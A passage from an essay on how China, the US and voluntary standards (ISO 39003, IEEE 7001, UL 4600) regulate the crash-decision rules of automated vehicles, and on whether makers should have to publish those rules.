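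China helped draft the UN rules. In January its delegate told other experts that China's national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate mandatory standard for recording data from automated vehicles took effect in January 2026. More detail would make it easier to check how a vehicle brakes or detects people, but a maker could pass every such check without having any rule for choosing between people.

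### The United States

American carmakers don't need federal approval before they sell a vehicle. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It publishes the reports, although companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential. The reports describe what happened, such as the vehicle's speed and whether anyone was hurt, but not the alternatives the software rejected. NHTSA can demand further documents in an investigation. It leaves courts and states to decide who was at fault, according to the National Law Review.

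The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require makers of automated vehicles to prepare safety cases. Representative Bob Latta introduced it on 5 February, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later, 12 to 11. The National Law Review expected further changes before the full committee could approve it. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the committee had passed a different vehicle-safety bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles. Another bill, on surface transport, had a section about automated commercial vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

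Even if the bill passes, NHTSA might not see most of the safety cases. The National Law Review says makers would have to submit them. But Smart Cities Dive reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected to an earlier draft because it didn't require makers to send them to the government routinely. Lawmakers would need to settle whether makers must submit them, because if a maker keeps its safety case to itself, regulators could at best consult it after someone has died.

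NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will last at least a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Since July, California police have been able to send makers notices of traffic violations by driverless cars. These notices can affect a company's permits, but they concern offences such as illegal U-turns.

### Standards that nobody can fail on ethics

Makers can also follow voluntary technical standards. Of these, ISO 39003, from 2023, deals most directly with ethics. This guidance lists ethical questions to consider when designing how a vehicle makes decisions, but it doesn't recommend particular outcomes or set limits that a vehicle could fail to meet.

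IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from 2021, has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, each from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A regulator could set a minimum level and reject vehicles that fall below it. However, the standard measures how much people can find out about a system, not whether they should approve of it, so a car openly programmed to put its passengers first could score well.

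UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. An independent assessor checks whether the maker has considered the relevant dangers and supported its claims with evidence. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or cover the ethics of how the vehicle behaves. An assessor could reject a safety case because the maker ignored pedestrians, but not because the maker considered them carefully and then chose Stay.

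### Should makers have to publish the rule?

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that pedestrians bear the risk without choosing the vehicle. They can influence the rule only through politics, and to do that they need to know what the rule is. Testing can't fully reveal it, since makers with different moral judgements can build vehicles that behave identically.

Disclosure could also backfire, because some buyers would compare crash rules and choose the car that protected them best, and makers would compete to offer it. Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, warns that cars favouring their occupants could gain a competitive advantage and become the norm. Kasap therefore wants the law to impose ethical settings before automated vehicles become widespread, to prioritise minimising overall damage, and to require that life-and-death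 decisions be explained. The danger is greater in the United States, where no federal law bans passenger-first rules, than in the EU, which already bans them. American lawmakers who required disclosure would need to ban such rules at the same time.

Makers have good reason to fear liability. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned when their car's fuel tank caught fire, though a judge later reduced the sum. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which an engineer estimated that deaths in such fires cost the company $2.40 per car. A document that scores the passenger's death at the wall as -6 could look just as callous. Complying with the SELF DRIVE Act wouldn't protect makers from such lawsuits.

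But keeping the rule secret gives a company little protection. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. Under a new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, courts can order a maker to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. A company that avoided writing a rule would still have to explain why its vehicle hit the wall. Fear of liability is a better argument for making every company disclose its rule than for letting each decide, because if all of them had to disclose, a jury would have less reason to treat such a document as a sign of callousness. Makers might prefer a rule set by law, since they are not liable under the directive if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement.

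Trade secrets are a weaker objection, since a crash rule has little commercial value compared with the rest of the software. European inspectors can already examine confidential material without publishing it. A regulator could continue to inspect the rest of the software this way and publish only the crash rule.

Makers also worry that people will exploit a known rule, for example by stepping in front of a car to force it into a wall. Under the MEC specification, this would take two people, because the car would stay in its lane for one. If the software failed to recognise one of the two, the car would stay in its lane and might kill them both. Stepping out early, when the car can still stop, would be much safer and requires no knowledge of the crash rule. If publishing exact thresholds still seemed too risky, makers could give them to the regulator and tell the public which considerations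 the rule includes and how much weight each one gets.
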